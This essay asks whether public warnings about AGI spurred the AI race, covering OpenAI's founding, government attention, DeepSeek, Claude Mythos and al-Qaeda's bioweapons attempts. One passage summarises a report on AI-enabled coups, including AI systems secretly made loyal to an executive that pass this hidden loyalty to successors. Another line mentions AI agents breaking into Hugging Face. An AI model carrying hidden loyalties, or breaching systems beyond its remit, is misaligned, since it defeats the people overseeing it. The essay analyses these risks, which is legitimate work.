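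Of the two cases, OpenAI better supports the worry that early warnings helped to start the race. A donor who thought AI was an ordinary business would have had little reason to fund a non-profit to keep Google from controlling it. In April 2016 Musk said that he and the others had created OpenAI because of the danger of AI and the need to spread its power widely. But when Altman emailed Musk in May 2015, he was asking a man well known for his fear of AI to support a project, and he might have described it differently to someone else.

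### Altman's thanks to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many of "us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

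*Open AI Dangerous Technology*, an article from spring 2023, suggested that the post could be read as trolling. Yudkowsky plainly did not regard his part in the story as an achievement. By then he had lost nearly all hope that humanity would handle AI responsibly. On a podcast in early 2023, he said that the founding of OpenAI had led him to cry alone late at night and think that this was what humanity would choose to do.

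The evidence supports Altman's claim about DeepMind, at least regarding the Summit. His claim about OpenAI has less support in the documents. None of the 2015 emails in the compilation mentions Yudkowsky or Bostrom, while Google and DeepMind come up repeatedly. Altman knows what he was reading in 2015 and may still be right, but his word is the main evidence. He also had reasons to make the claim, since crediting AGI companies' existence to their most prominent critic makes the critic look foolish and the companies look less responsible for the danger.

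Torres goes further than Altman and thinks it plausible that there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people who warned about it. Torres lists many connections. For example, Tallinn helped to fund Anthropic as well as DeepMind, and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, had contributed to Yudkowsky's mailing list in the early 2000s and called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. These connections show that the founders moved in the same circles as the people giving warnings, but not how many others heard the same warnings and did nothing, because a warning without effect leaves no record. Of the 800 people at the 2009 Summit, only the few who funded or founded something are remembered. Someone who read *Superintelligence* and abandoned a plan to build AGI would leave no record either, so the missing cases could include people the warnings deterred as well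 as people who ignored them.

### What people said about raising awareness

Some people who worried about AI in the early 2010s wanted an alternative to a race. *Book review* describes Hassabis's hope of gathering the best developers in a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, which could go slowly and get safety right. Mallaby writes that to believers in this vision the founding of OpenAI "represented the Fall". On that view, publicity was dangerous because it could attract new entrants, each of which would make caution harder, as in Armstrong's model. Hodson reports that DeepMind was wary of publicity for a different reason, fearing that the prospect of AGI would scare the public.

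Those who wanted to speak out had a reasonable reply. In one online exchange, a participant argued that campaigners were mostly spreading awareness of the risk, not the capability, and asked how anyone knew that better-informed politicians would start an arms race instead of cooperating. To this participant, the benefit of awareness seemed clear and the harm highly uncertain. The other participant answered that researchers could work on safety without the public understanding it, and compared convincing the public of the danger to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Neither had much evidence, and the first admitted that awareness could do net harm but thought it unlikely.

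On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court files wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The message cited *Should AI Be Open?*, a December 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarised the worry fairly: if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, openness helps anyone unscrupulous who has enough hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

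This correspondent objected to the spread of technical knowledge, not to the existence of another competitor. Many people who feared AI welcomed OpenAI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, counted OpenAI's creation as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. So it wasn't obvious at the time, even to people worried about AI, that a laboratory founded out of that concern would make the race worse.

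Most outsiders ignored early warnings about AI. In the 2026 essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj recalls that people at the time rolled their eyes and compared such fears with *The Terminator*. But the few who took the idea seriously included several very wealthy technologists. The response rate in the earlier formula was therefore low across the whole audience but high among the few people best able to build AGI. This makes the worry about attention hazards more reasonable for the early 2010s than the general indifference to AGI would suggest.

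### Would the race have come anyway?

The case against blaming the warnings starts with the technology. In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their tiny company within months. One of those students was Sutskever, who would go on to co-found OpenAI. Results like this gave large firms a commercial reason to invest that had nothing to do with superintelligence. *Book review* reports that by late 2012 Thiel was refusing to put more money into DeepMind, partly because AI had become too mainstream for him. (The reviewer finds this bizarre.)

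Mark Zuckerberg rejected the warnings, so Facebook's pursuit of AI is a useful test of whether they helped to start the race. In 2016 he called Musk's fears "hysterical". Two years earlier Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. When OpenAI was recruiting in February 2016, Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and was paying another $800,000. Apple was offering people $550,000 plus, presumably, stock. By September Microsoft was willing to sell OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. These firms were already competing hard for the few people who understood deep learning.

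A race of some kind was likely once several rich firms wanted the same technology. Founders who started later could have told themselves they were preventing a monopoly, without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Musk might still have funded a rival to Google without the warnings, though perhaps with a different pitch. On this view, the warnings affected who built AI, and perhaps when, more than whether anyone built it.

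Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer disagrees, and points out that hostile nations have agreed on nuclear treaties. The reviewer also notes that, by Mallaby's own account, Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China, so rivalry between states can't explain why it began.

Commercial demand also doesn't fully explain the race. A firm that pays well for image recognition isn't necessarily trying to build AGI, and even the firms that were trying didn't all choose the route that worked. Around 2019, DeepMind underestimated how much language models would improve with size, and it fell behind for a while. According to the journalist Karen Hao, quoted by henryaj, Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to use all ten thousand processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer to train a single language model, GPT-3. Many of his colleagues doubted that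 it would work or preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei was an early member of the effective altruism movement, which had drawn people to AI by warning about it. In 2021, he and six others from OpenAI founded Anthropic. Torres reports that Tallinn led its first large funding round, worth $124 million.

henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. But in 2019 hardly anyone else was preparing to spend millions of dollars on training one language model. If warnings brought in the people who made that bet, they probably moved the race forward by some amount, even though commercial interest would eventually have produced one. How much is anyone's guess. A year or two seems easier to defend than Torres's suggestion that there would otherwise be no race, because that would require Google, Facebook and Microsoft to have kept paying for better AI for a decade without noticing where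 it led.

### When a demonstration does the work of a warning

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in a five-game match in Seoul. Hodson puts the audience at 280 million. In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie, China's best player, and in July the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese technology companies, called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, and many people have repeated the phrase.

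The sequence fits his claim, but it also fits other causes. The Chinese government had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before the match in Seoul. Four of its agencies issued a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, two months after the match, so they had probably started writing it earlier. The Obama administration published its own reports on AI that October, which gave Beijing another reason to respond. Officials can hardly have drafted a national strategy in the two months after Ke Jie lost. The Chinese state was already interested in AI before AlphaGo, though AlphaGo may well have raised the plan's ambition or helped its supporters to get it approved.

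Even this weaker effect is larger than any effect the documents show from warning a government in those years. A minister who watches AlphaGo win can see that somebody's method works, like the rival in Bostrom's example of the bomb, but one who reads *Superintelligence* has to decide whether to believe a philosopher. Demonstrations also give rivals a result to match, and companies stage them for commercial reasons regardless of what campaigners say.

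But warnings can also lead to demonstrations. A warning can persuade one rich person to start a laboratory, which years later produces a demonstration that persuades many more people. The company that built AlphaGo found its first investor at a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to start, and the company that released ChatGPT had founders who said they feared AI.

People who demonstrated AI capabilities didn't always foresee that they would encourage competitors. Willison (2026) reproduces an email from the trial, dated 1 October 2022, in which Altman told OpenAI's board that a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, in some haste, after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Rivals then launched their own products, and investors put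 in more money. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after the release.

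## How much attention states and firms pay, and to what

By the spring of 2023, powerful people were clearly paying attention to AI. They can do so in at least four ways, which run roughly from general to specific: treating AI as an economic priority, making AGI a goal, pursuing AI that automates AI research (which might speed up everything else), and considering a particular dangerous use, such as breaking into a bank's computers or overthrowing a government. An actor can skip steps. The claim that attention hazards are out of date holds only if top-tier actors have already reached the more specific steps, because they could still learn something new from a warning about any step they haven't reached.

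### What the companies fund

The largest firms clearly treat AI as an economic priority. After first-quarter earnings in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

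These totals also include ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, warehouses. They are only a rough measure of interest in AI and a poor measure of interest in AGI, since a shareholder who expects only better advertising and office software could approve much of the same spending. Company leaders' statements are better evidence of interest in AGI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) reports that Altman expected the first AGI before the end of Donald Trump's second term, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all trying to build AI that could improve itself.

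They have since set dates and published measurements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both companies were assessing their own work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But they are clearly paying attention. They already plan to use AI to speed up AI research, so a campaigner who mentioned the possibility would not be alerting them to it.

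### What governments attend to

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he had started a process to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the White House Situation Room and played out what the United States and China might each do in a race. The details remain secret. In December 2022 Campos was still advising people not to publicise the risks of AGI while governments knew little about it, but at least one part of the American government knew more than he thought.

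That interest didn't last. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which promoted data centres, energy supply and the removal of "onerous regulation". It said that experts understand frontier systems poorly and called for research on controlling them, but it didn't mention AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, said most people in the administration thought a rapid cycle of self-improvement was overblown and unlikely. Within three years, the White House went from planning for AGI to largely disbelieving in it, though its officials had surely all heard of the idea. So the person on LessWrong who argued that governments "could still pay less attention" was right.

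The language changed again on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to run a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Trump has clearly heard of superintelligence, but the accord is about how companies police themselves and doesn't commit the government to building anything.

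China's leaders have made AI an economic priority at least as firmly. In August 2025, eight years after the national AI plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan. Its targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

France and Britain, both middle powers, show how much priorities can differ among smaller rich countries. In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. That is roughly double what Campos thought France could put into AGI on its own, but the money was private, much of it foreign, and mostly for data centres. Britain's state-run AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, so the country pays close attention to particular misuses without running its own AGI project. Britain has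 been slower to legislate. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

| Actor | What it says | What it funds or encourages | What clearly has its attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | AGI is near, and AI will help to build its successors | Data centres and models that do research | All four steps, including misuse in cyberattacks |
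| US government | America must dominate AI; since September 2026 it also speaks of superintelligence | Private data centres and energy supply | AI as an economic and military priority; AGI by name |
| China's leadership | AI should spread through the whole economy | Adoption in industry and services | AI as an economic priority; AGI is in dispute |
| Britain | AI should bring growth, and models need testing | A state institute that tests models | AI as an economic priority; particular dangerous uses |
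| France | France should be a leading place to build AI | Private investment in data centres | AI as an economic priority |

People who worry about AI sometimes describe this pattern by calling governments "AI-pilled" but not "AGI-pilled". They debated its implications in early 2025, when the White House asked the public what its AI plan should contain. One participant thought telling officials about AGI could do little further harm, since governments were already doing most of what someone hoping to speed it up would want. Another was unsure whether to mention it, because officials who understood the danger might slow development, but they might also decide to build AGI first and be careful when they got close, or keep it from terrorists and then keep it for themselves.

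The participant who saw little to lose was right about permits and power stations, but a government that came to believe in AGI could do much more, such as merging the leading companies into one national project. In November 2024 a commission set up by Congress to study China's economy and security recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The administration hasn't adopted that idea, so persuading it that AGI is close could still do a lot of good or harm.

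### Is China's leadership racing to AGI?

Colbourn and others argued that warnings could do little harm because the AI race had already begun. In the American debate, the most important race is with China, and people disagree about whether China's leaders have joined it.

People who think China is pursuing AGI can point to the Politburo's call in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much weaker idea. They can also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is its goal. Many American statements about the race are vaguer. Trump's foreword to the Action Plan says that competitors "race to exploit these technologies", which fits China's AI Plus plan and need not refer to AGI. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, warned in January 2025 that China could "outcompete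 us in AI", which could happen without China building AGI first.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China's leaders are racing for superintelligence. The AI Plus plan supports him, because its main targets are for how many people use today's AI products, and a government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably have set different ones. But a government can leave AGI out of its plans while its companies race towards it. The American plan of the same summer didn't mention AGI either, though American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars and saying openly that they wanted to build it.

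The diplomacy of September 2026 hasn't settled the question. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term, but China's statement, reported by the Express Tribune (2026) in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing may have been avoiding a commitment, or it may just dislike the phrase.

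This uncertainty weakens the claim that attention hazards are out of date. If China's leaders are already racing to build AGI, they learn nothing from American speeches about it. But if they are mainly interested in using AI in factories and phones, a loud enough American campaign could still persuade them that AGI matters more than they thought. Anyone who argues that it is harmless to say China is racing, because China already is, therefore relies on a disputed fact.

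### DeepSeek's release

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By the company's own figures, R1 matched some of OpenAI's best models at a far lower cost. The release is a useful test of whether new attention still changes what leading states and firms do, because they already knew about AI but learned how close a rival had come.

TIME reports that DeepSeek's release overturned a common belief in Washington that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI. In February Vice President J.D. Vance told an audience in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In March Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, wrote to the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for fewer regulations. The July plan gave the leading companies much of what they wanted.

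But much of this was under way before anyone in Washington had time to respond to R1. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety the day R1 came out. A day later he announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. The congressional commission had proposed its Manhattan Project two months earlier. The venture capitalists who supplied many of the new administration's technology staff had long resented Biden's rules. Even in TIME's account, DeepSeek strengthened a belief the White House already held.

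Lehane used DeepSeek's release to argue for fewer rules at home, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that it made limiting chip sales to China more important. Investors at first concluded that companies might need fewer chips if good models were cheap, and on 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value. The four big spenders nevertheless raised their capital spending that year and planned a larger increase for the next.

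The order of events was similar in Beijing. Xi invited Liang to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025, and the detailed AI Plus plan followed in August. The government had introduced the AI Plus slogan in March 2024, so DeepSeek didn't start that policy either.

DeepSeek therefore affected the effort of actors who were already aware. It revealed no new option to the American government, but it gave people who wanted to go faster a good argument against those who didn't. Emery-Xu and his co-authors would predict this when a state learns that its rival is closer than it thought. The effect on policy was probably real but fairly small, since most of the policies already had supporters in office. DeepSeek was also a demonstration, like AlphaGo. A campaigner warning the same officials would have had to persuade them without a working model to show them.

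### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected partners, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important systems before other developers built similar models. The announcement both warned of one dangerous use of AI and demonstrated it.

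Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. In May the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Its staff were clearly working on the subject, but testing models was already their job. The American and Chinese governments agreed on their incident channel in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so nobody can say how much Mythos contributed to the agreement.

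OpenAI was also paying attention before the announcement. Two months earlier, on 5 February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" ability in cyberattacks, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In September it placed GPT-6 Astra in its top category, "Critical", and restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI may have copied its rival or followed its own safety framework, which predates both models.

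JPMorgan Chase already knew that criminals attack banks, but Anthropic gave it a powerful tool for finding its own weaknesses and a reason to use it quickly. If other partners responded in the same way, the announcement made actors who already knew of the danger more careful, and the effort term in the formula was negative. But companies like to publicise defensive work, while an intelligence agency that responded to Mythos by speeding up its own hacking programme would have kept quiet, so the publicly known responses are probably more protective than responses overall.

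In both tests, well-informed actors changed what they did after news arrived, although few of them learned anything wholly new. News about DeepSeek mostly encouraged haste, while news about Mythos, as far as outsiders can tell, encouraged repairs. One difference is that Anthropic offered its partners something useful to do with the news, while the obvious response to DeepSeek was to speed up.

### Does talk of a race bring one about?

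If aware actors still respond to news, they may also respond to how people describe it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that the language of a race carries risks separate from those of a real race, because people who believe they are racing have a reason to neglect safety and treat foreign researchers as enemies. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) similarly argued that if each side acts on the belief that the other is racing to build superintelligence, the belief can become true.

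In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, explains who benefits from such talk. He applies the idea of "securitization", which here means exaggerating a threat to national security to win money or support. Defence contractors can sell weapons by warning of a Chinese or Russian victory. AI companies can raise money on the promise of AGI and then call for safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Lindsay compares this to how officials and firms once exaggerated the threat of catastrophic cyberwar when espionage was the more common danger.

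Lindsay thinks the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is approximately zero, a view that many people in the field would reject. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on that estimate, because a contractor gains from frightening a minister whether or not the threat is real. But Lindsay describes motives and gives no case in which a government changed its policy because of such talk. Lehane's letter to the White House comes closest, but he was asking for something its staff already wanted to do.

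TIME describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising, in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played the governments and companies in a race to AGI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody spent anything on safety at first. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity. The game's designers believe that AGI is near and dangerous, and they built this into the rules, so the session can't show whether real governments would accept that premise. But it offers a little evidence that experienced people who accept it may race even when a moderator is telling them where that leads.

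In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because the advantages of automation were too great to forgo. If he was right, the race causes the rhetoric, and campaigners can do little harm by talking. Sullivan argues that winning is pointless unless the winner's AI works for people rather than against them, so a government can try to win and still pay for safety. Whether rhetoric causes races is largely untested. Nobody has compared similar governments that heard different accounts of the same rival, and doing so would be hard because so few governments are in contention.

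### When the possible abusers run the projects

Most warnings about misuse concern outsiders such as criminals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the strategic effects of advanced AI, warns about insiders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think the people most likely to use AI to seize a country are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who are also the people most able to act on the report's advice.

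Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. The argument is that advanced AI could remove that check in three ways. A leader could replace people with AI that obeys the leader alone. An executive could secretly make AI systems loyal to himself, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to later systems they design, until it reached the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. All three require AI well beyond what existed in 2025. In August 2025, on the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of such a coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up".

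The main text of the paper does not discuss whether it might give ideas to the people it warns about. It includes several short stories in which someone successfully seizes power. In one, the head of a government AI project surrounds the White House with robots that are secretly loyal to him. But the paper does recommend that AI companies redact their own assessments of coup risk before publishing them, and it accepts that some details should go only to trusted people because they could enable misuse.

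They justify the report mainly by timing. They think the subject is understudied, and safeguards have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup, so work has to begin early. They also hope that, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, people will broadly agree that no small group should be able to. Even powerful people should want that protection against one another. And they suspect that many leaders would attempt a takeover only if it were easy, so modest obstacles could prevent most attempts. Davidson also said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that power grabs are much less likely if companies publish their best analyses of the risks, including threats from insiders.

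Another reason to publish, which the authors don't spell out, is that telling the maker first, as researchers do with software flaws, doesn't help when the maker may be the threat. A private warning to an AI company's chief executive would inform the person who might misuse it, but not the employees, auditors and legislators who could stop him. Davidson wants employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and they can't do that unless they know what to look for.

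The report probably teaches would-be dictators little about the general idea of using AI to seize power. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and OpenAI's founders were already writing to each other about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. Hidden loyalties that pass from one generation of AI to the next are a less familiar idea, but anyone who controlled AI good enough to carry out that plan could ask it for plans. The report is more likely to help a would-be usurper earlier, when leaders are deciding who may give orders to military AI and who may see how companies train it. Those are also the decisions the report most urges others to watch.

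Publicity may make a coup harder. On AXRP, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain that plotters succeed by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already joined them, which is why they seize radio stations. In one of Forethought's stories, officers hack the AI that advises the armed forces so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Soldiers who have heard of that trick might be slower to believe such a message.

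Davidson told AXRP that being explicit about coups helps people think clearly, but that in many settings the word "coup" sounds extreme and seems to accuse particular people. He would often rather talk about "system integrity", meaning that an AI does what its makers claim and that nobody has tampered with it. His stated reasons were about persuasion, but the milder phrase also draws less attention to what someone could gain by tampering.

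The most serious danger in publishing may be that leaders will believe the report and fear one another. An official who thinks the head of a company could take over the country may support strict audits or install a loyal friend to run the company. Someone who expects a rival to seize power may decide to seize it first, much as OpenAI's founders, fearing Google, started a competitor. Forethought's appeal to shared self-interest works best on leaders who don't know who will come out ahead, and it will be much less persuasive once one of them thinks he knows.

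## What weapons history shows about lower-tier actors

Terrorist groups rarely leave a record of why they chose one weapon over another, but al-Qaeda's leaders left one by accident. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message about biological weapons to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing the fear that people could make them simply, from easily available materials.

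States had known about biological weapons for decades. The United States had developed them before renouncing them in 1969. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) records that the Soviet Union secretly built the largest programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had ratified in 1975, and that Iraq had run a covert one since 1974. If Zawahiri's account is right, pointing a terrorist group towards the idea was still hazardous despite all this attention from top-tier actors. His message is the best-documented case of an attention hazard, so it matters whether it is genuine and whether he was right about his own group.

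### A stolen computer

The message comes from a desktop computer that a looter sold to the Wall Street Journal for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), thieves took the computer from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been its main user, and it held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* adds that American officials confirmed to the Journal that the files were authentic.

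*PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) describes a letter typed on the computer in May 2001, asking the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud to give an interview to a journalist named Karim Touzani. On 9 September, two men posing as journalists killed Massoud with a hidden bomb, and one of them carried a passport in Touzani's name. The letter supports the view that al-Qaida leaders used the computer. A forger could have added it after the killing, but he would also have had to invent hundreds of routine office documents to go with it.

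### The Yogurt project

Atef and Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999 and called it "Yogurt". History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes an article by Alan Cullison, the reporter who bought the computer, which put the programme's proposed start-up budget at only $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri's reading list for the project included books from 1921, 1949 and 1964.

Zawahiri thought the fastest, safest and cheapest course was to find a specialist. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, report that al-Qaeda then recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He used his professional standing to visit a laboratory in Europe, but he failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and he complained about the lack of money. Leitenberg adds that he wasn't willing to do any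 of the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. He worked in Kandahar for some months in 2001, until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory there. He then tried to start again in Indonesia, but the man he approached at a microbiology institute refused to cooperate. Malaysian authorities arrested Sufaat in December.

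Experts disagree about how far he had got. A presidential commission on American intelligence concluded in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than analysts had assumed, though it questioned the reliability of some of the reports behind that judgement. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the CIA's work on the subject, called the anthrax project "sophisticated" in a paper for the Belfer Center. Harmouch, who runs a consultancy that advises governments on terrorism, argues in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2025) that the group had the technical ability but that relentless American pressure stopped it. Leitenberg thought that al-Qaeda had apparently never obtained a dangerous strain or even begun laboratory work.

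The first attempt failed before the invasion. Rauf had a secure base and access to European scientists, but he obtained nothing usable. The invasion cut the second attempt short, so nobody can know what Sufaat would have achieved in five years.

### Whose warning was it?

Leitenberg traces Zawahiri's remark to a television appearance by William Cohen, the American defence secretary, in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. According to an earlier book by Leitenberg, a photograph of Cohen with the bag was later found in Afghanistan. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg, who generally wanted stronger defences against germ weapons, criticised the performance and warned that exaggerating the power of such weapons could inspire terrorists to acquire them.

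George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave a different explanation in his memoirs. He wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he is right, the interest came from a demonstration, as with AlphaGo, rather than a warning. The two explanations overlap, though, because the cult's activities were one reason American officials had begun to talk so much about biological weapons. Zawahiri may have got the idea from officials who were reacting to the Tokyo attack.

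Al-Qaeda had also wanted unconventional weapons for years before the letter to Atef. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, testified in 2001 that he had tried to buy $1.5 million worth of uranium for the group in Sudan in late 1993 or 1994. Harmouch writes that the group paid, but the Los Angeles Times (2001) reports al-Fadl's statement that he didn't make the purchase. McCloud and Osborne (2008), in *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden*, consider his testimony important only if it proves credible. Prosecutors also asked him about chemical weapons in Khartoum, and The New York Review of Books reprinted the exchange. Middle East Forum's *Trying Usama bin Ladin in Absentia* presents his answers as evidence that al-Qaeda worked with Sudan's ruling party on both chemical and biological weapons.

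Zawahiri also had expertise closer to hand. Bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a "religious duty" in 1998, and in 1999 Zawahiri chose a chemist known as Abu Khabab to head the programme. The Combating Terrorism Center's profile *Abu Khabab* (2011) concludes that he had probably begun his career in Egypt's chemical weapons programme in 1975 and later joined Zawahiri's Egyptian group.

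Zawahiri's claim is therefore hard to take literally. He was a doctor, and he must have heard of germ warfare before the American official's demonstration with a bag of sugar. Part of the difficulty is that "these weapons" is ambiguous. Leitenberg takes him to mean biological weapons, but the journalist Peter Bergen, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, adds "chemical and biological" in brackets. The claim is almost certainly false if Zawahiri meant chemical weapons too, given Abu Khabab's past, but if he meant only biological ones, only the disputed testimony about Sudan contradicts him.

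Nearly all of this evidence fits a weaker reading that still amounts to an attention hazard. Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill very large numbers of people and was choosing among weapons, which is the search Bostrom described, and it took its enemies' alarm as a hint about where to look. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises the possibility that frustration with a stagnant nuclear programme led the group to set up a biological one around 1999. That would explain why al-Qaeda was open to an alternative, and the American warnings would help explain why it chose biological weapons.

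Zawahiri may also have exaggerated the enemy's part. He was promoting a project to a colleague, and saying that the Americans feared it would have helped his case. But that argument would persuade only someone who took American fear as evidence that a weapon was worth having, and a public warning might attract the same person.

The warnings probably turned al-Qaeda towards biological weapons, or at least made it move sooner, but it already wanted weapons of mass destruction. After the Tokyo attack, its leaders might have had the same idea within a few years even if Cohen had said nothing.

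### Leitenberg's complaint

Leitenberg, a scholar of arms control, was angry about how American officials had described the threat. Between 1995 and 2001, he wrote, the favourite phrase was that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, had written that a kilogram of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. Leitenberg replied that a far larger quantity might kill between zero and 95,000 people. He found the same exaggeration in exercises run by the government and think tanks. The designers of one, Dark Winter, assumed in 2001 that each person with smallpox would infect ten others, about three times the historical average, which made it almost impossible for the players to contain the outbreak.

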